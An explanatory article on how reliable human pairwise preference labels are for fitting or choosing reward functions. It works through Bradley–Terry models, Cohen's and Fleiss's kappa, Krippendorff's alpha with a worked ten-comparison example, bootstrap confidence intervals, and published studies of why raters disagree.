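# How reliable human preference judgements are for choosing reward functions

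## How human comparisons are used to choose a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number for what it did, and gradually changes its behaviour to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function. For a simulated robot, the reward function calculates a number from the robot's positions and movements at each moment, and these numbers are added up over the run. For a chatbot, it usually gives each answer a single number, based on both the question and the answer. Developers use the reward function to specify what they want, so a mistake in it tends to cause a mistake in the system's behaviour.

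Developers often cannot write a good reward function themselves, so they use people's judgements instead. A rater looks at two behaviours, which together are called a comparison, and picks the better one. This answer is called a label. With enough labels, developers can use them to help build a reward function or choose between existing ones. But raters disagree with each other, and the same rater may answer the same comparison differently a week later. Whether the labels can support the choice of a reward function depends on how much the answers differ and why.

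### Why a reward function is hard to write

Some goals can be measured with a single number. A program racing alone on a track only needs to minimise its lap time. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that when there are other cars, the reward function must also cover the rules and etiquette of motor racing. Most people recognise good sportsmanship when they see it, but hardly anyone can write it as a formula over speeds and distances. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought learning from comparisons to large neural networks, gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot can often satisfy a simple approximation by behaving in a way that nobody wanted.

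Even a reward function with three numbers can rank behaviours wrongly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Under these sensible-looking numbers, a car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 on average, more than the parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked, and they can make that judgement without arithmetic. To get the same ranking from the reward function, the designer would have to set the crash below −90, a threshold few people could name without doing the sum.

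In language tasks, there may be no correct answer for a reward function to encode. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. A reader can choose between them without being able to write either one or list what makes a poem good.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

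If a developer asks for scores, say from 1 to 5, one rater may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and a rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. In a comparison, one person judges both items at the same time, so a general tendency to be harsh or generous largely cancels out. However, a comparison gives less information than a score, because it has only two possible results, while a score from 0 to 100 has about a hundred.

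*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) measured the trade-off in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 100 workers to give numbers or compare pairs. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the larger number, and counted a tie as half an error.

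| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines* | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
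| Relevance of image results* | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

*These two tasks had no right answer, so "error" is the share of answers that disagreed with each other.

Direct comparisons did better than scores on every measure. If people compared two items by first scoring each in their heads, scores converted into comparisons should have done as well, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare that way. The result is weaker evidence for reward functions than it looks, because the big gains came in tasks with a true answer, such as judging distances, while the two matters of taste improved by 2 and 5 percentage points. Some of the time saved may also come from one answer covering two items.

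*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data* tested whether direct comparisons and comparisons derived from scores follow the same distribution. Its results are a further sign that scores and comparisons measure somewhat different things.

The full paper, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), covers six Mechanical Turk experiments and reports stronger evidence of a difference in the more subjective ones (photo ages, search results and taglines). This pattern is suggestive at best, because the paper measures evidence by p-values, which also depend on the number of answers, and that number ranged from 388 to 1,000 per experiment.

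Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores. They also tested the learning step alone, replacing human scores with exact scores from the task's own reward. Comparisons worked much better for simulated robots, whose rewards vary widely in scale, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) finds similarly mixed results in the later literature, with gains for comparisons in mathematical reasoning and in ranking speech quality. The case for comparisons therefore rests mostly on people finding them easy to make consistently, and less on any general advantage in training.

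### Fitting a reward model

The more common use of labels is to learn a reward function from them. The result, usually a neural network, is a reward model. Fitting one requires an assumption about how rewards turn into labels, and the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

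P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. Then the difference d is 1, and the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, that a rater picks A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Raters should therefore disagree less often as the difference in reward grows.

Training uses the formula to infer the unknown rewards from the known labels. An algorithm adjusts the network to make those labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. With the 73% above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B, so an unexpected label has a stronger effect on the network than an expected one.

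Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the difference between them, d, or any predicted label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level. A reward model can score one answer above another even when both are poor. Lambert makes the same point about labels in *Preference Data*, noting that the chosen answer is often just the less incorrect of the two.

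Christiano and colleagues ran the process as a loop. The system acted, raters watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, the reward model learned from their labels, and the system trained on the updated rewards. A rater could also call two clips equal, or call them impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. With 700 human labels, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in most of the simulated robot tasks. With 900 labels, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips. The researchers had seen no clear way to write a reward for backflips by hand.

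### Picking one of several finished candidates

Developers can also use labels to find which of several existing reward functions best fits people's judgements. The candidates may come from different engineers or training runs. Each candidate ranks the same pairs that the raters judged, and its concordance is the share of labels it matches. In the driving example, the four behaviours (safe trip, parked, crash, and the car that crashes one time in ten) form six pairs. The reward function with −50 for a crash matches the human ranking on five of them, a concordance of 83%. Muslimani and colleagues' trajectory alignment coefficient puts such counts on a scale from −1 to 1.

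Concordance takes account of order but ignores size, so two candidates with perfect concordance can rank a new behaviour in opposite ways. A candidate that sets the crash at −100 matches all six pairs, and so does one that sets it at −1,000. For a car that crashes once in a hundred trips, the first candidate gives an average of 8.9, well above the parked car's 0, while the second gives −0.1, just below it.

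Testing candidates this way is attractive because it saves training time. Ma and colleagues, at Sony AI and partner institutions, had a language model write many reward functions for a racing game. Fully training one production-level driver takes about ten days, so they first discarded the candidates that agreed least with stored preference labels. A model that interprets video produced those labels, but the procedure would be the same with human raters.

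The two uses overlap. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a spacecraft, guided by an expert's labels on 15 pairs of clips. The participants adjusted the weights 44 to 50 times on average, so the researchers turned to an algorithm that fits the reward to labels instead. The risks still differ between the two uses. A neural network is flexible enough to fit wrong labels. Finished candidates don't change to fit the labels, but the choice between them may depend on only a few labels, and all the candidates may be bad.

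### What agreement and disagreement can mean

Reliability is how consistently different raters, or the same rater at a later time, give the same comparison the same label. Researchers often report it as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Validity is whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure, and high reliability does not guarantee it. If every rater favours the longer answer regardless of its content, they will agree with one another and the reward model will learn to value length. Lambert lists wordiness and flattery among the biases that pass from preference data into models. Sometimes raters cannot see what matters. Standard robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces in the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because torque is not visible in a video clip. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models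 this problem mathematically. Its target is the judgement a rater would reach after weighing all the relevant information, and it treats the label as a measurement of that judgement filtered through limited attention. Adding raters who miss the same information would increase confidence in the wrong answer.

Raters may disagree because some of them made mistakes or because they want different things. Random errors, such as misreading an answer or pressing the wrong button, tend to average out over many labels, provided that raters are right more often than wrong and do not err together. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any label at 95%. But if one careful rater wants a brief answer and another wants a thorough one, repeating the question will not make them agree. The fitted reward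 can look the same in both cases. If two of three raters choose A, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to that pair alone will set the probability of A at two thirds, whether the third rater made a mistake or preferred the other answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", since the resulting score depends on who was asked and how the method combines their answers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right treatment of disagreement depends on the raters' role. It can count as noise when raters stand in for the designers, but when they report the views of a population, the spread of opinion is part of what the developer set out to learn.

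### Ten comparisons and two candidates

An invented data set illustrates the difficulty. Three raters, R1, R2 and R3, each judge the same ten pairs of chatbot answers. In each pair, A is the first answer and B the second. A developer has two finished candidate reward functions, F and G, and the last two columns show which answer each candidate scores higher.

| Pair | R1 | R2 | R3 | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
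| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 6 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 7 | A | A | B | A | B |
| 8 | A | B | A | B | A |
| 9 | B | B | A | B | A |
| 10 | B | A | B | A | B |

The raters are unanimous on pairs 1 to 6, and both candidates match them there. On pairs 7 to 10 the raters split two against one, with R1 always in the majority. F matches R2 on all four of these pairs and G matches R3, so the two candidates always disagree. Nothing in the table explains the splits. R2 may have been careless on pairs 8 and 10, or R3 on pairs 7 and 9, or the two may have different ideas of a good answer. The developer must use these thirty labels to decide whether to train the chatbot on F or G.

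## Measuring agreement between raters

### Percentage agreement

The ten comparisons above give three different percentages of agreement, depending on how one counts. All three raters chose the same answer on 6 of the 10 comparisons, which is 60%. Between pairs of raters, R1 and R2 match on 8 comparisons, R1 and R3 on 8, and R2 and R3 on 6, which makes 22 matches out of 30, or 73%. Of the 30 individual labels, 26 match the majority choice for their comparison, which is 87%. Anyone who reads "87% agreement" in a paper needs to know which of these the researchers calculated.

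Chance alone also produces a lot of agreement. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B agree half the time. Three coin-tossers are unanimous on 25% of comparisons, and each of them matches the majority 75% of the time, because each rater's own label counts towards the majority. A fairer measure divides the raters' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For the pairwise figure this is (0.733 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.47. The other two percentages also give 0.47 when corrected for their own chance levels.

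The agreement expected by chance rises when raters give one answer much more often than the other. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) asked 37 professional raters whether human-like behaviours were present in a sample of 924 chatbot messages, with three raters per message. The raters gave yes-or-no labels rather than comparing messages, but the same arithmetic applies. They agreed 95.57% of the time on whether the chatbot referred explicitly to a friendship or romance with the user, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.101. For empathy, they agreed 55.57% of the time, and alpha was 0.111. The friendship figures imply that only about 2.5% of those labels were "present". Raters who chose labels at random, but answered "absent" that often, would agree on about 95% of messages.

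### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced a chance correction for two raters in 1960:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each rater gives each answer. If one rater picks A 60% of the time and the other 50%, they would both pick A by chance on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of comparisons and both pick B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so P_e is 50%. In the running example, each rater picks A five times out of ten, so P_e is also 50%, and Cohen's kappa is 0.6 for R1 and R2, 0.6 for R1 and R3, and 0.2 for R2 and R3.

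Fleiss's kappa, from 1971, works for more than two raters if every comparison has the same number of labels. It pools all the labels to calculate chance agreement. The example has 15 A's and 15 B's, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.47.

When raters have opposite habits, pooling their labels to calculate chance agreement changes kappa. Suppose one rater picks the first answer 90% of the time and another picks it 10% of the time, and neither reads the answers. They agree on 18% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa is 0, because that is exactly the agreement expected by chance from their separate rates. With pooled labels, the two answers are equally common, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is −0.64. A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's labels treats the raters as interchangeable, so the pooled calculation is more relevant.

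### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but it counts disagreement. It came out of content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement that chance would give. Alpha is 1 when raters never disagree and 0 when they disagree as often as chance predicts. It falls below 0 when they disagree more than that. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommended alpha as the standard measure because it works for any number of raters, for small samples, for several kinds of answer and for incomplete data.

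The calculation starts with a coincidence matrix, a table of how often each label occurs alongside each other label on the same comparison. Take every ordered pair of labels from two different raters on one comparison, and count each pair as 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of labels on that comparison. Three raters produce six ordered pairs, each worth a half, so every comparison adds 3 to the table. A unanimous A adds 3 to the A–A cell. A comparison with two A's and one B adds 1 to A–A, 1 to A–B and 1 to B–A. The ten comparisons together give:

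| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The two off-diagonal cells hold the disagreements, so D_o = 8/30 = 0.267. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the thirty, without replacement, differ. There are 30 × 29 = 870 ordered ways to draw two labels, and 2 × 15 × 15 = 450 of them give an A and a B, so D_e = 450/870 = 0.517. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.267/0.517 = 0.48.

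Fleiss's kappa was slightly lower, at 0.47, because its expected disagreement is calculated as if the first label were put back before the second is drawn. A label can then be paired with itself, which lowers the expected disagreement from 0.517 to 0.5. The gap between the two measures is (1 − κ) divided by the number of labels, which is 0.018 here and would be under 0.0002 with 3,000 labels.

Missing labels need no special treatment. If R3 had skipped pair 10, that comparison would have two labels, an A and a B, and each ordered pair would count 1/(2 − 1) = 1. The matrix would hold 11 for A–A, 10 for B–B and 4 in each of the other cells, and alpha would be 0.47. A comparison with only one label drops out because there is no second label to compare it with. A developer who buys a single label per comparison therefore cannot measure agreement, and usually has to send some of the comparisons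 to a second rater.

### Ties and strength of preference

When raters have only two options, a pair of labels either matches or doesn't. When they can also call a tie or indicate how strongly they prefer a response, the researcher must decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. Alpha handles this with a distance function, which assigns a number to each pair of labels. In the article on *krippendorffsalpha*, an R package, alpha is one minus a ratio, which is the average squared distance between labels on the same item divided by the average squared distance between labels from the whole data set.

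The choice of distance can change alpha a great deal. If each of the four outvoted raters in the running example had answered "tie" instead of choosing the other answer, the data would have 13 A's, 13 B's and 4 ties. A nominal distance counts every mismatch as 1, so A against a tie counts the same as A against B, and alpha is 0.58. An interval distance places A at −1, a tie at 0 and B at 1, and squares the differences, so A against a tie counts 1 and A against B counts 4. Since no comparison has both an A and a B, the observed disagreements are all between an answer and a tie, and alpha rises to 0.85.

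Lambert describes two scales that researchers use to record strength of preference. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale leaves out the tie. The interval distance assumes that all steps on such a scale are equal. An ordinal distance avoids this assumption by counting how many of the labels fall between two grades.

Researchers usually reduce these graded answers to a choice of A or B before they train a reward model, as Lambert notes. If one rater finds A slightly better and another finds B slightly better, they are close together on the graded scale but contradict each other in the training data. If both prefer A but one prefers it strongly, the training data show no disagreement. Alpha on the graded answers measures whether raters agree about strength, but the reward model is trained on the reduced labels, so developers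 need to calculate alpha for those too. Full rankings of several answers require measures such as Kendall's tau and W.

### The order of the answers

Krippendorff's alpha depends on how often raters use each label. In content analysis the labels have fixed meanings, but in a comparison of two chatbot answers, "A" often just means the answer on the left. Swapping the letters on some of the comparisons can therefore change alpha, even though every judgement stays the same.

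Preference data sets often store the winning answer first and the losing one second. If the running example followed this order, with the majority's choice always named A, the table would have 26 A's and 4 B's. The observed disagreement would still be 8/30, but the expected disagreement would fall to 2 × 26 × 4 / 870 = 0.239, and alpha would drop from 0.48 to −0.12. The raters would seem to agree less than expected by chance, although none of their judgements had changed. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the letters at random.

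When the letters A and B are assigned to the two options at random, raters choose each letter about equally often, so expected disagreement is close to one half in a large data set. Alpha is then roughly 2P − 1, where P is the pairwise agreement. For two-way choices, alpha therefore adds little to a properly counted percentage agreement, although it is easier to compare with other reliability figures.

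Raters may also habitually pick the first answer. How this affects alpha depends on how the researcher shuffles the answers. Suppose, as an extreme case, that three raters always pick the answer on the left.

Suppose three raters always pick the first answer they see, without reading either one. If the answers appear in a fixed order and the researcher records positions, every label is an A. Expected disagreement is then zero, and alpha is undefined because its formula divides by zero. Suppose instead that the answers come from two chatbots and the researcher records which chatbot each rater picks. If the researcher shuffles the order once per comparison and shows all three raters the same order, they all pick one chatbot on about half the comparisons and the other on the rest, so alpha is 1. If the researcher shuffles separately for each rater, the choices are random and alpha is close to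 0, as it should be for raters who don't read the answers.

*PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tested a method for giving chatbots a consistent personality. Three raters read 90 pairs of dialogues, each with one dialogue produced using the method and one without it, and chose which better matched a description of the character. The researchers shuffled the order within each pair once and showed all three raters the same order. They balanced the orders so that a habit of choosing the first or second dialogue would not favour either version overall. However, if the raters shared such a habit, the matching choices it produced would still count as agreement. Alpha was 0.52, but it is unknown how much of that, if any, came from position.

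Their alpha also depends on how often the new method won, because they converted each choice into the name of the chosen version before calculating it. If each version won half the votes, an alpha of 0.52 would mean two raters agreed about 76% of the time. If one version won 80% of the votes, chance agreement would be higher, and the same alpha would mean they agreed about 85% of the time.

### Close pairs and easy pairs

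Alpha depends on which comparisons the researcher chose as well as on the raters. For example, raters might all share the same reward function and differ only through the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model. On pairs whose rewards differ by 1, two raters agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61, and alpha is about 0.21. On pairs whose rewards differ by 3, the same raters agree 91% of the time, and alpha is about 0.82. An equal mix of the two kinds of pairs gives an alpha of 0.52.

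Ranking two data sets by their alphas makes sense only if their comparisons are similar. A data set that pairs good answers with nonsense will have a high alpha, while one that pairs answers from two versions of the same chatbot will have a low one. Lambert gives an example of the second kind, in which he was asked to choose between two ChatGPT answers that were very close in content. To compare two groups of raters fairly, a researcher would give both groups the same comparisons.

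The running example has the same problem. Alpha is 1 on pairs 1 to 6, but −0.22 on pairs 7 to 10, where the raters split two to one, the most that three people choosing between two answers can disagree. Only these last four pairs distinguish F from G, so the alpha of 0.48 for the whole set overstates agreement on the labels that matter. A developer can find the comparisons on which the candidate reward functions differ before collecting any labels, and measure agreement on those alone.

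### The usual thresholds

Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data below 0.667. These thresholds are conventions from Krippendorff's work on content analysis. The minimum is supposed to be higher when a wrong conclusion would have more serious consequences.

Other scales are more lenient. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed calling a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", but they based their categories on personal opinion and gave no evidence for them. Meng and Chen describe their alpha of 0.52 as moderate. Ibrahim and colleagues use a scale on which anything below 0.67 is poor, and agreement on all 13 of their behaviours falls below that. They point out that earlier studies of subjective judgements about chatbots found similar levels of agreement.

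The alpha thresholds of 0.8 and 0.667 are poorly suited to preference data. If the two responses in each comparison are randomly labelled A and B, two raters must agree on 90% of comparisons to reach 0.8 and about 83% to reach 0.667. If raters also follow the Bradley–Terry model with one shared reward function, and the reward difference is the same for every pair, that difference must be about 2.9 to reach 0.8 and 2.3 to reach 0.667. A developer could meet the thresholds by removing close pairs, but the reward model would then learn less about small differences in quality.

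Labels that fail the test can still be useful in large numbers. Take a pair whose rewards differ by 1, where alpha is about 0.21. A single label is a poor guide to the better answer, but if a hundred raters judge the pair, about 73 will choose the better answer, with a standard error of about 4, which is clearly different from an even split. A single wrong label matters less to a reward model, which combines many labels, than in content analysis, where researchers often treat each text's category as a fact in later analysis.

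A low alpha does matter when the decision depends on a few labels, as it does for F and G. It also matters when raters were supposed to apply written rules, since low agreement then suggests that the rules are unclear or that raters ignored them. With further assumptions, a developer can convert alpha into an error rate, which is more useful than a general threshold for alpha when deciding how many labels to buy. Agreement between raters doesn't show whether one rater would give the same label a week later.

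### A confidence interval for alpha

Ten comparisons are a small sample, and another ten from the same source would probably give a different alpha. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which treats the data set as a stand-in for the larger collection it came from:

1. Draw ten comparisons at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more, and others will not appear.
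2. Keep all three labels of each drawn comparison together, and calculate alpha for this new set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the results.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

For the running example, the interval is about 0.01 to 0.87, so the thirty labels are compatible with agreement barely above chance and with agreement that passes the strictest of the usual thresholds. Drawing single labels instead of whole comparisons would break the link between labels on the same comparison, which is what alpha measures.

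The interval narrows slowly as comparisons are added. If the share of split decisions stayed at 40%, a margin of 0.1 on either side would require about 160 comparisons with three labels each, and a margin of 0.05 would require about 660. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for text-analysis software, suggests, as a rule of thumb, using at least enough comparisons to expect five chance agreements on each category. When two raters use A and B equally often, they agree on A by chance in a quarter of comparisons, so the rule requires 20 comparisons, twice as many as the running example has.

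Researchers should resample the unit they drew independently, which is often larger than a single comparison. Meng and Chen's 90 comparisons came from 30 characters, each in three scenes, and a character with an unclear description might cause disagreement in all three. Resampling whole characters would account for this. Meng and Chen used the bootstrap for differences in average scores but gave no interval for alpha. If the 90 comparisons were independent and each version won about half the votes, the interval would run from roughly 0.39 to 0.65, entirely below even the lower threshold.

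Resampling comparisons also treats the raters as fixed, so the interval describes how agreement might vary if the same three people judged new pairs. Three raters provide very little evidence about how a different three would have answered.

### Published figures for preference data

The best-known figures for agreement between raters date from 2022. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reports that the raters who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had produced none of the data agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic) reports about 63%. That figure measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, so part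 of the gap may come from comparing two different groups of people. The two companies also used different questions and answers, and the paired answers may have been closer in quality at one company than at the other.

Some smaller studies report alpha. In *BabyStories*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to write better stories. Two graduate students picked the best and worst story from each set of four, and alpha was 0.4657. This is close to the 0.48 of the running example, but the tasks differ. Two people who pick the best of four stories at random agree only a quarter of the time. If alpha was calculated for picking one story from four, and each position was picked equally often, the students agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 73% in the running example.

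Zhao and colleagues then had the two students discuss each disagreement until they settled on a shared answer. The researchers derived five comparisons from each of the 100 sets, giving 500 for the reward model: the best story beats the other three, and the two middle stories beat the worst. These comparisons don't record the original disagreements. They are also not independent, so anyone calculating a confidence interval from them would have to resample the 100 sets.

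| Study | Judgement | Raters | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Better chatbot answer | Raters who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.45* |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Better chatbot answer | Separate group of raters | 77.3% | 0.55* |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Better chatbot answer | Researchers and crowd workers | About 63% | 0.26* |
| Zhao and colleagues (2023) | Best and worst of four stories | 2 graduate students | Not given | 0.47 |
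| Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) | Behaviour present or absent | 3 per message | 56% to 96% | 0.10 to 0.62 |
| Meng and Chen (2026) | Better of two dialogues | 3 per comparison | Not given | 0.52 |

*Calculated here as 2P − 1, which assumes that A and B were equally common.

The alpha values for comparisons lie between about 0.26 and 0.55, all below the threshold under which content analysts would discard the data. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this range for a mixture of close and easy pairs, even when raters share the same tastes. One would expect the same range from raters with different tastes, so alpha alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

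Meng and Chen's study also suggests that people are more consistent when they compare than when they score, in line with the earlier experiments by Shah and colleagues. Raters scored each dialogue from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and the researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which plays the same role for numerical scores as alpha does for choices. The values ran from 0.56 to 0.65, but they describe the average of three raters' scores, and averaging removes some of the noise. The standard conversion to a single rater, v / (3 − 2v) for a value v, gives about 0.30 to 0.38, lower than the alpha of 0.52 for comparisons. The evidence is weak, because the comparison asked a different question from the scores and the shared order may have raised its alpha.

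The large data sets that companies use for training would provide better evidence, but few of them are public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent human data sets he names are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. He also writes that companies buy such data in weekly batches, over a contract of perhaps six weeks, and expect to throw away more of the early batches because of quality problems. A buyer who calculates one alpha for the whole contract could miss poor agreement in the first weeks, so it makes sense to calculate alpha for each batch and to repeat some of the same comparisons in every batch.

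## Why raters disagree with each other and with themselves

In the running example, the right response to the split labels on pairs 7 to 10 depends on what caused the split. If a rater was careless, the developer should check that rater's work. If the answers were almost equally good, more labels may help. If the raters want different things from a chatbot, the developer has to decide whose preferences count.

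### Sources of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a rater who scored the same chatbot reply 47 out of 100 once and 1 another time. The reply only repeated the user's question word for word, so the rater probably hadn't read it before giving the 47. Researchers look for such lapses by including items with an obvious answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two chatbot responses were, and they gave identical pairs the top score 46 times out of 48. This rules out gross inattention but not an occasional slip on harder pairs.

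Raters also disagree when the instructions leave a case open. If the instructions ask only for the "better" answer, a rater has to guess whether a rude but correct answer beats a polite one with a small mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) treats this disagreement as noise and recommends practice rounds and small pilot studies to find it. But it warns against defining everything in detail. It describes researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by type of violence and concentrated on getting high agreement. The raters agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

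When two answers are about equally good, a rater who must choose one picks almost at random. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas written by AI systems and could call a tie. Two raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one saw a tie and the other didn't. If the rater who saw a tie had instead picked a side at random, opposite choices would have risen to at least 33%.

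Two raters may also interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues use the example of "helpful", which can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Suppose a user has just lost a job, and one chatbot lists benefits to apply for while the other offers sympathy. Even if the raters would agree about what the user needs, they may choose differently because they interpret "helpful" differently, and each would probably make the same choice again a week later.

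Other raters understand the question the same way but hold different values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One chatbot replied that there are none, and the other listed some. Kraus and Kroll place rating tasks on a scale from observable facts, such as the number of words in a document, to judgements that draw on the rater's own beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. In between are patterns that guidelines can define but that remain ambiguous in some cases, such as what an unclear picture shows. Kraus and Kroll argue that researchers should correct disagreement about facts but preserve disagreement that comes from beliefs.

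Finally, a rater may have no settled preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion, which he called a non-attitude, and to answer out of politeness. In other cases people form a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater saw the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, and scored it 87 and then 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which thought came first.

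### What split comparisons look like

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two data sets made up mostly of real requests to chatbots. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, either calling a tie or marking a slight or significant preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs. The researchers treated a difference of 1 point as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one.

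One analysis of the preference datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 counted a comparison as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them had only slight preferences or saw ties. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. Those disagreements probably didn't arise because the two answers were close in quality.

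The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging comparisons in each data set. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more comparisons from each set, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages in each column below add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
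|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the chatbot is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
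| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Differences in length were the most common cause of disagreement in both data sets. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers had 356 and 53 words. Refusals mattered much more in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from a collection of harmful requests.

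Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to, because it has no row for careless raters. The "errors" are errors in the chatbots' answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently. Even if a rater pressed the wrong button, someone who reads the two answers afterwards can usually find a difference in length or format. The analysis also covers only comparisons on which raters diverged, so it cannot show whether differences in length are more common in these than in unanimous ones. The strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of real differences in taste.

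The researchers then tested whether reward models distinguish unanimous comparisons from split ones. Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar rewards when people are divided about them. They trained Bradley–Terry models on each data set, once with majority labels and once with every rater's label, and tested the models on 500 new comparisons from each set.

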